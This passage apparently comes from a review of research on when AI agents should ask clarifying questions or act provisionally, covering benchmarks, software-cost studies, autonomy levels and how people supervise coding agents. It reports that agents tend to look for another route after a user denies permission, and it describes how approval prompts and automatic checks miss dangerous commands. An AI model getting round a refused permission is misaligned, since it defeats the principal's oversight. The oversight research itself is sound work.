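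The researchers counted a model as solving a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the goal or the input was missing.

| Missing fact | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
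| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped nearly as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but didn't help at all by 70%. The tasks are so short that the 10% point comes after the first action, or at most the second. One task asked for data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, and agents without further guidance produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent that learned at the start that the user wanted CSV got it right. By the halfway point, two of three models had begun building around JSON and had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

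The abstract describes the value of goal information as almost gone after 10% of the run, but the table shows a slower decline. An answer at 30% still achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. The samples are also small. The row for goals on MCP-Atlas covers 18 combinations of a task and a model. Agents solved 14 of them when the answer came at 10% of the run, and 9, 8, 7 and 7 as it came later. The drop from 14 to 9 is large enough to take seriously, but each later difference is at most one combination.

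On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped. An answer about the goal at 90% of the run raised the share of tasks solved from 46% to 71%, and an answer about the input raised it from 63% to 75%. Across the four kinds of missing fact and five timings on this benchmark, an answer beat no answer in 19 of 20 cases.

This flat pattern may be partly an artefact. With full instructions, the model needed only one action for some of these repairs, and in those tasks all five messages arrived together after the first action, which makes late answers look more like early ones. In some cases, agents also did better with an early message than with full instructions, perhaps because a separate message stands out more than a phrase in a long request. If so, some of the gain came from emphasis and would have appeared whenever the message arrived.

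The other results are harder to use. On TheAgentCompany, even agents with full instructions solved only 20% of the tasks used to test a missing goal and 29% of those used to test a missing input, so the timing of an answer could make little difference. On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 12% of the tasks used to test a missing constraint, whether or not they had the constraint.

### Are late answers worse than none?

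The full results don't support another claim in the abstract, that leaving any kind of clarification until after the middle of the run is worse than never asking. In the 22 comparisons between an answer at 70% or 90% of the run and no answer, the late answer did better in 12, the same in 4 and worse in 6. None of those 6 was on SWE-Bench Pro.

Where late answers scored lower than no answer, the gap was usually tiny. For goals on MCP-Atlas, late answers scored 39% and no answer scored 40%. The largest gap, 40% against 60%, comes from five combinations of task and model, so it is a difference of one combination. The strongest evidence of harm is in the input row on MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 90% scored 25% and no answer scored 33%, a difference of about two combinations out of 28. A late answer could do harm, for instance if an agent breaks a finished report while converting its figures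 to thousands, but this experiment doesn't establish that it usually does.

Gulati and colleagues describe the benefit of an answer elsewhere in the paper as declining continuously, without a sharp cut-off. They looked for the latest point at which an answer was significantly better than none, and found one only for goals and constraints, at 30%, in tasks where the missing fact decided success. With samples this small, a later answer could help without the difference being statistically significant.

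*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that late information helps. The researchers left a necessary detail out of 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a project page, and supplied it 60% of the way through the agent's original run. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 22 tasks without the detail and 91 with it. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, completed 14 without it and 36 with it. For each model, at most five tasks that succeeded without the message failed with it. The researchers designed the messages not to invalidate earlier progress, which kept commitment low. The bound would predict that late answers keep much of their value in such tasks.

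### Wasted work

Gulati and colleagues also measured wasted work, meaning actions the agent took before the message but not in the run with full instructions. They report it as a share of all actions before the message on two benchmarks and as a count on the third.

| Benchmark | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
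| TheAgentCompany | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.7 actions | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The percentages understate how much the waste grows, because an agent has taken more actions by the time a later message arrives. In an MCP-Atlas task of ten actions, 38.4% at the first mark is less than half an action, while 52.9% at the last is nearly five. But the percentages also overstate the waste, because they count some useful actions as wasted. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customers may list every table in the database, which helps it even though an agent with full instructions would skip that step.

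On TheAgentCompany, 78% of the actions before the last message also appeared in the run with full instructions. Agents began by opening a browser and finding the right page, which they had to do whatever the answer was. Most of their work was useful for every goal, though they had not been told to order it that way.

Length therefore explains how much work a late answer can waste, but not how fast the answer loses value. Answers lost value fastest on MCP-Atlas, the benchmark with the shortest tasks. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to its tasks usually having a single correct approach, so a wrong choice in the first few actions spoils most of the run. When repairing a program, by contrast, the agent can go back and edit the file.

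The researchers found that different models tended to succeed on the same combinations of task and timing, and took this as a sign that the effect of timing is a property of the task. But the models' results would overlap in this way even if timing had no effect, because some tasks are harder than others for every model.

The experiment also doesn't measure deliberate provisional action. Nobody told the agents that a fact was missing or that they should keep their work easy to revise, and nobody reviewed a draft. The agents mostly guessed without saying so, and the correct answer arrived at a preset point. An agent that knew it was guessing could leave the steps that depend on the guess until last, keep old versions and show its assumption early. Its commitment at the halfway point might then be much lower. The study doesn't show how much lower, or whether low enough commitment would remove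 the advantage of asking first.

### Trouble using a late answer

A late answer can also reduce an agent's accuracy when the agent has done nothing it would need to undo. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted language models while they reasoned about mathematics and programming problems without taking outside actions. They inserted a necessary fact at points between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the fact came late. They attribute about 80% of the errors after such updates to what they call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check the new information and work it into its answer.

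Adding brief guidance after the update eliminated the loss on two sets of easier mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones. The problems and timing were unchanged, so the loss on the easier problems came from how the models handled the update. The main tests used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may handle updates better. Still, some of the loss on MCP-Atlas could have the same cause, in which case better models would reduce it without any change to the tasks.

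Long conversations give models more to lose track of. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one, the agent had complete instructions from the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and added requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had complete instructions. When the requirements came gradually, it solved 26.7% and took about three times as many steps. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

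The researchers examined 287 failed runs and labelled the causes. About a third of the labels were for requirements the agent had received but forgotten to build, and about another third were for ordinary technical mistakes. About 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so part of the drop is due to a fault in the test.

The drop doesn't show that these agents should have asked first, because a real principal might not have been able to write the complete instructions. In a closer comparison, the simulated user provided requirements when the agent asked for them. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each solved 29.3% of the tasks in this version, compared with 22.7% and 25.3% when the user revealed requirements gradually. The differences are five and three tasks, and in both versions the agents solved far fewer tasks than they did with complete instructions.

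*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of questions on 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. In one version, the agent inspected the files and questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, then wrote the software without further contact. In the other, it could alternate between asking questions and coding.

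| Model | Tasks passed, questions before coding | Tasks passed, questions during coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% |

The researchers also tested how well the agents could explain what the client wanted, and those that had alternated did worse at this too. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents mixed up old assumptions with current requirements. The agents may also have asked fewer or worse questions once they had started coding. These two models were among the weakest of the nine in the study, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with stronger ones.

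The result favours asking first, at least for these models, but the test left out one of the main benefits of starting early, which is that seeing early code can help a client work out what they want. The simulated client had the complete requirements throughout.

### The cost of change in software projects

Software engineers have argued about late corrections for decades. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm published a widely copied curve showing that the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and the later stages of large projects, and much less in small ones. The data came from IBM, the engineering company TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs.

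The usual explanation for why a late answer causes more rework is that more work already depends on the earlier interpretation. If a team misunderstands one sentence in the requirements, it may later have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" a hundred times as expensive as fixing it early, and explained that they had added the word deliberately. For small, noncritical systems, the ratio was closer to five to one. Good design could reduce the ratio even in large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the program. They also wrote that a team shouldn't count useful changes prompted by a prototype as avoidable mistakes.

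Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that most later writers who repeated the claim relied on Boehm's book or related work, and that much of the original data was no longer available. They looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and didn't find it. For errors that arose in the requirements, the median time to fix was 13 minutes in a review of the requirements, 10 minutes when developers tested single units of code, and 24 minutes when they tested the whole system. No increase came close to a hundredfold. The only statistically significant increase was for errors from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the requirements review.

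Some errors took much longer to fix than the median. The 90th-percentile time to fix a requirements error, which one error in ten exceeded, rose from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 minutes in system testing. Fix times varied so widely that the researchers couldn't distinguish this rise from chance. An agent deciding whether to ask should consider these slow fixes, since a few of them can take more time in total than many quick ones.

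The 171 projects differ from the ones Boehm described. All followed the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that had developed and promoted it. The median project lasted about two months. The records stop before delivery, so they don't include the work of fixing a program that customers already use. About a quarter of the errors were in documentation, and most took minutes to fix. Probably few were comparable to spending a month building the wrong product because nobody had asked which one the customer wanted.

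Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been missing because it occurs only in some projects or only in very large ones, or because modern tools and methods have made old decisions easier to change. Programmers in the 1970s often worked with punched cards, while a programmer today can rename something throughout a program with one command.

Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) plots the time taken to fix 7,000 errors in a safety-critical project against the number of stages between making a mistake and finding it. Fix time rose modestly, roughly with the square root of that number, so an error found four stages later took about twice as long to fix as one found in the next stage. The data come from a single project, and the plot treats all stages as equally far apart.

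The blog post also points out that finding an error early takes effort. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a program that runs. Similarly, a principal may ignore a list of ten questions but open a draft. If a late correction takes twice as much work as an early one, an agent can accept the extra work in exchange for the principal's attention. If it takes a hundred times as much, the agent should try much harder to get an answer at the start.

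### Asking after a first look

Waiting can also make a question better, because the agent may not know what to ask until it has seen the material. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining how short a quick stop is. An agent may assume from the request alone that the database marks quick stops. It would have to look at the database to learn that it records only durations.

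The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. The model asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and related documents, and about 11% when it had only the request. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both halves often appear in the request. The size of the difference reflects the design of the benchmark, which deliberately includes gaps that appear during the work. Still, an agent that asks all its questions before opening a file will miss gaps of this kind.

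Exploration can also make a question unnecessary, for example when the room booking or past invitations show whom the principal probably meant. Suppose five minutes of reading has a 60% chance of settling the matter, the delay is a loss of 0.2 units to the principal, and asking is a loss of 1 unit. Reading first and asking only if necessary gives an average loss of 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 units, compared with 1 unit for asking immediately.

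Reading first doesn't conflict with the advice to ask early, because reading commits the agent to very little. The agent can still ask before it takes a step that depends on the answer and would take a lot of work to redo. The agents in *SWE-Clar* that asked before coding worked in this order. They could inspect the client's files between questions but couldn't start building.

On the short MCP-Atlas tasks, the agent may have only an action or two for such a look. A longer task usually gives it more to read before it has to choose, so delaying a question can do less harm than on a short task, although delaying too long does more.

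Exploring before asking has its own risks. Trinh and colleagues found that no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the programming tasks, although all of them could explore the code. They report that exploring a large program led agents towards plausible but wrong solutions. An agent that finds an old function called "active_customers" may assume, without checking, that the firm still defines "active" the same way. It can guard against this by listing what it is unsure of before it opens any files, then checking whether it has found evidence for each answer.

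Some requirements will come up late however well the agent times its questions. Li, Wang and colleagues examined when real Upwork clients first mentioned requirements that were missing from their original requests. On average, 69.2% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began building, or whether an earlier question could have revealed the later requirements sooner.

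## Autonomy, and whether a correction comes and takes effect

Acting provisionally is safe only if the principal's correction reaches the agent and changes what it does. Suppose the assistant has filtered the list to 400 active customers, but the principal meant all 1,200. The principal has to see the list, notice that people are missing, and say so while there is still time to invite them, and the assistant then has to act on the correction. The rule for one question covered all four conditions with a single number, d, the chance that the principal notices an error.

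### How the chances multiply

If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it have held, a correction takes effect with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of wrong guesses go uncorrected. In the earlier example, where the assistant was 70% sure of its guess, acting was better than asking only if d was above about 93%. For d to be that high, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

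An agent or its designer gains most by improving the condition least likely to be met. Suppose the principal sees 95% of the work, notices 60% of the errors in the work they see, and objects in time to 95% of the errors they notice, and the agent changes course after 90% of those objections. A correction then takes effect for 49% of errors. Raising the chance of noticing from 60% to 80% increases this to 65%, while making the other three conditions certain increases it only to 60%.

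A question can fail too, because the principal has to see it and answer in time, and the agent has to use the answer. But the principal doesn't have to find the problem, since the question points out what is unclear. If each of these three conditions is met 90% of the time, a question succeeds 73% of the time. Its failures also tend to do less harm. An assistant that gets no answer knows the question is still open and can hold the invitations, while one that gets no correction may take the silence for approval.

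### Levels of autonomy

The principal's chance of seeing the work, noticing an error and objecting in time depends on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it proceeds without the principal watching or approving its steps. Engineers have long graded automation in a similar way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels, based on the role left to the user, that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

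| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the user can correct the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Directly, at any step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Pauses the agent or asks for changes |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions | Refuses approval |
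| 5 | Observer | Watches a log | Switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. They illustrate the levels of autonomy with a user who wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a casual format with bullet points and asks the user to confirm it. It also displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments, so a user who misreads or skips the plan gets no reminder to check it.

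At level 5, an agent can neither clarify a request first nor act provisionally. It can't ask the user anything, so it has to guess, and a user who sees a mistake in the log can't message the agent about it. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though they see a place for them in closed simulations, where mistakes don't affect the outside world.

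Most deployed agents don't run for long on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Designers therefore can't tell from an agent's unaided accuracy how much of the principal's attention it will need.

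An autonomous assistant may have to wait for a reply to a question because the principal is away. The principal's absence also makes a wrong guess more likely to go unnoticed. The first effect favors acting and the second favors asking, and either can be larger. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its guess. With the principal at the next desk, asking loses 1 unit and a correction takes effect 95% of the time, so acting loses 0.87 units on average and is slightly better. When the principal leaves for a day of meetings, asking loses 3 units, including the wait, and the chance of an effective correction falls to 50%. Acting now loses 3.3 units on average, so the assistant should ask. If waiting is more of a problem and asking loses 4 units, it should act.

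In this example, acting loses at most 6 units on average, the expected regret of a silent guess. The loss from waiting has no such limit and grows as the March event approaches. So if the principal is away long enough, acting is better, unless the stakes are also much higher, as they would be if the next step were to delete the records.

The best time to ask is often just before the principal leaves. A question that would be answered within a minute at five o'clock may go unanswered until morning if the assistant asks it at ten past. This can conflict with the advice to look at the material before asking, because an assistant that spends ten minutes in the database may find that the principal has gone home. But the assistant can see that "them" is unclear without opening the database, so it can ask about that immediately and look for less obvious gaps afterwards.

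### How people supervise coding agents

The best field data on supervision come from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, turn by turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, so in ordinary use the principal can see the result almost immediately. But the longest turns grew longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

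Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, in which the agent doesn't ask before each action, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead watch for problems and step in.

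That seems plausible, but other explanations also fit. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so has less need to interrupt it. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen and may have supervised agents differently from the start. Most importantly, the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

Many interruptions weren't corrections. Users provided missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of them. In 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% because they wanted to change the requirements. If the 32% figure also applies to experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

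Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or seek approval (11%). Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude itself categorized the reasons, and the data cover only one company's product.

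In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The developers interrupted their agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, by rejecting the work, correcting it or reporting that it had failed. So they made most of their corrections after the agent had stopped. A programmer loses little by waiting, because the code is still on their own machine. But if an assistant is sending invitations, a principal who waits until it has finished may be too late to stop them.

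The rate of pushback shows that these developers often notice problems, but they may notice fewer when the agent writes nearly all the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Developers in these sessions kept 65.0% of what the agent wrote, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their security figures suggest that less scrutiny is part of the reason, since the code from these sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that developers and agents wrote together. However, the researchers did not assign developers to a way of working, and people who leave everything to an agent may also be less experienced or care less about security.

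### When approvals are frequent

Having an agent ask for approval at every step is a less reliable way to ensure that the principal sees the work than one might expect, because people check each request less carefully the more requests they get. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Ji and colleagues cited. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Part of the difference is that most commands are safe and many plans are debatable. But plans also come up less often and show more of how the agent interpreted the request, so they are probably a better place for it to state an assumption.

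To measure how much people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a principal caught only 13.6% of wrong guesses, the assistant in the earlier example would have to be 94% sure before acting, close to the 95% it needs when nobody checks.

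The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The company was also promoting a product, an automatic check that replaces most prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but noted that the check still missed 11%.

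The automatic check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably not block an assistant that filters a copy of the list by the wrong rule. If the check replaces the prompts, the principal has fewer chances to see what the assistant has assumed. But the prompts may not have helped much, since a principal who clicks through a request to run a filter is unlikely to learn from it whom the assistant has left out.

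*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

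People can also read the agent's work carefully and still miss the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, work that visibly failed, or work with a silent defect. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted what they saw. A wrong guess about a request is usually a silent defect, because the work runs without errors and looks finished.

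Better displays may help people notice an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

An agent shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the principal agrees with its choices. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when a deadline was near.

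### Whether the agent changes course

After the principal objects, the agent still has to act on the objection. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents described a gap between their ability to watch an agent and their ability to control it, and some had to make similar corrections repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how agents tend to look for another way to do something after a user denies permission for it. If a principal refuses to let an assistant send 1,200 emails through the firm's mail program because the guest list is wrong, the assistant might try an outside mailing service instead.

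Laban and Hayashi (2025) provide the best-known evidence that language models have trouble revising an earlier answer, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user gave the general request first and then revealed at most one further piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours. It then has to replace that answer with the correct one, five hours, when the user mentions the melting.

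Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. The models could often still do the tasks, but less consistently. Their score on a good run fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause problems.

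Laban and Hayashi suggest that models fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution too early, and then keep relying on it after new facts contradict it. In support, they compared conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when the first attempt came in the last fifth than in the first, though scores didn't always rise steadily. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, fell from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last.

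This comparison is observational, because the models chose when to answer. They may have answered early when a problem's gaps were hard to spot, and such problems may be harder to solve anyway. The comparison also covers only coding and arithmetic, because in the other four kinds of task the models nearly always attempted an answer straight away, which left nothing to compare.

The simulated user also never objected to a wrong answer and only supplied the next fact, so the model had to notice the conflict itself. Explicit corrections may work much better. *Wink* (2026) describes a program that watches a coding agent, detects when it departs from its instructions and tells it what to do instead. One agent was collecting code changes by hand, although the user had told it to use a particular review tool, and it switched to the tool once the program pointed this out. Agents recovered in 90%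 of the conversations with one such intervention and in about 80% of those that needed several. Departures from instructions the agent already had are probably easier to fix than a plan built on a wrong guess.

How much a correction helps also depends on its kind. In web tasks where Zou and colleagues had users change a request partway through, agents that never received the message did much better when it withdrew part of the request than when it made another kind of change. Receiving a withdrawal mainly helped agents finish sooner. A principal who says "Forget the menu" is asking for less work, whereas "I meant all the customers" requires the assistant to replace an assumption.

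### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the split-instruction test with five models, including two from 2026. The gap is the difference between the scores with complete and split instructions, averaged over the six kinds of task.

| Model | Gap, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
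| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The newer models lose less than GPT-4o but still lose a lot. These figures aren't comparable with the original 39%, which is a relative fall. The two experiments also used different settings, and GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second.

The researchers tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause failures by replaying finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). It improved results on tasks that involved calling software tools and worsened them on coding tasks, perhaps because writing code depends on the earlier draft. Replacing the replies with filler of equal length had nearly the same effect, so the improvement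 did not come simply from shortening the conversation.

They then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. But most single removals changed nothing, and about one in ten made the result worse. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether it did harm, so a rule such as "forget the last answer" won't repair a conversation.

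*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 recent model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, some of which include changes of mind. In one, the user raises a price from 99 to 129, later returns to 99, and expects the annual price to change accordingly. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. The researchers chose difficult conversations, some with more than a hundred requirements, and a response failed if it missed any of them. The test differs from the split-instruction test, and its results don't measure how often corrections fail in ordinary use.

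Repeating what the user has said helps somewhat. In Laban and Hayashi's follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with instructions in pieces. Its score rose to 65.3 when every message also repeated all the earlier ones, and to 76.6 with a single summary at the end, although in real use nobody knows which message will be the last. Models did nearly as well with a list of the pieces as with the original instruction, so a principal whose agent keeps returning to an old mistake may do better to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

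### Finding the wrong turn

Starting again throws away everything the agent understood correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method, Loci, that looks for the misunderstanding and repairs only that. Loci treats the agent's reading of each exchange as a record that rules out some of the user's possible goals. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one record may be wrong. Loci gives each possible goal a probability based on how well it fits all the records. The probability that a record is wrong is the total probability of the goals it rules out.

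In their example, a traveller says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Suppose it also correctly records that the traveller wants a direct flight for under $300. The traveller rejects the only flight that fits these records. Five other flights each break exactly one recorded requirement. Four leave after 6 p.m., and one costs more than $300. If the five were equally likely beforehand to be the one the traveller wanted, and the records were equally reliable, there is an 80% chance that the recorded departure time is wrong and a 20% chance that the recorded price limit is.

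Loci then deletes a record that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user to confirm one that is only fairly suspect, and otherwise leaves the records alone. The request for confirmation is a clarifying question, but it is well targeted because the rejected proposal has shown which record may be wrong.

Morosini and colleagues tested the method on a version of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B tries to identify an animal, food, object or place. They counted how many questions, checks and wrong guesses came between the model's first wrong guess and the correct answer.

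| Repair | Further interactions |
|---|---|
| Start again, knowing only that the guess was wrong | 41.84 |
| Check the records, latest first | 20.17 |
| Check the records, most suspect first | 11.97 |
| Delete, check or leave each record, as Loci advises | 8.14 |

In the four subject areas, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. The model was poor at finding its own mistakes. When the repair consisted only of checking records, Loci's order took 41.1% fewer interactions than the model's suggested order.

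The advantage was smaller in conversations about requirements such as a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Loci took 2.63 interactions, and starting again took 3.17. A user with only a few requirements can repeat them all quickly, so avoiding a restart saves less.

The method needs a complete set of possible goals, including the right one, and assumes the user hasn't changed their mind. The simulated users always answered reliably when asked to confirm a record. A request to tidy a customer list doesn't come with such a set of goals, as the remark about Hartmann showed. Even so, the assistant could write down its main assumptions, such as "active means bought in the past year", and ask which is least likely given the objection.

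### Going back without forgetting why

An agent can also return to a point before the mistake and continue from there. Restoring files or database records deals with the effects on the world, but the agent's context, the text its language model reads before each step, also needs repair. The agent may keep relying on information that is no longer true if it keeps all of its later context, or repeat the mistake if it deletes all of that context.

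Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, try to avoid both problems. Their system saves the state of the environment and the agent's context before each action. Periodically, or when the agent reports that it is stuck, a reviewing model judges whether the current approach is still promising. If not, the system restores the latest saved point before the cause of the trouble and carries forward a short memory of the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, since the restored state determines that.

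The researchers tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.89% |
| Go back, but keep no lesson | 69.37% |
| Keep the lesson, but don't go back | 70.48% |
| Go back and keep the lesson | 76.75% |

Going back and deleting the later context improved on no recovery by only 1.5 percentage points. Also keeping the lesson about why the agent had failed added another 7.4 points and reduced how often it went back, from 1.30 times per task to 0.92. The full method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of three task sets and three models. But on ScienceWorld it made about ten extra calls to the model per task to review progress and choose where to resume.

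In these tests, no principal told the agent or the reviewing model that the request had been misunderstood, so one of them had to discover the failure. A principal's objection should make the failure easier to diagnose, because the principal knows what the request meant. The simulated environments could also be restored, unlike an inbox that has already received an invitation.

Deleting the later context is especially risky after a correction, because the correction is part of that context. Suppose the principal has asked why Hartmann is missing, and the system returns the assistant to the point before it filtered the list. If the system deletes everything after that point, the assistant sees only the original request, has the same reasons to define "active" as "bought in the past year", and leaves Hartmann out again. The system should keep the principal's remark and anything useful the assistant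 learned about the database, but remove the statement that the list has been filtered, which is no longer true.

The lesson itself can be wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent that overgeneralizes from one failure may rule out options that would have worked. If the assistant stores the principal's exact words about Hartmann next to its interpretation, it can reread them when the next objection arrives.

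## Policies for asking for help during long tasks

In a long task, the agent has to choose at every step whether to act or ask for help. An asking-for-help policy is a rule for making that choice. The agent can't simply reuse the rule for a single question at every step, because the choices affect each other.

Small risks add up over a long task. In the earlier example, the assistant had to be 95% sure before making a guess that nobody would check. Suppose the customer-list task has 20 separate points that call for a guess, and the assistant is 95% sure at each and goes ahead. If the guesses are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. But 20 questions would probably wear out the principal's attention, as the frequent permission prompts did in Anthropic's test. The assistant can also go on for now and ask later, an option it doesn't have when there is only one decision.

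### Five kinds of policy

| Policy | When the agent asks | What the policy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Its confidence in the best guess is below a set level | How much a mistake matters |
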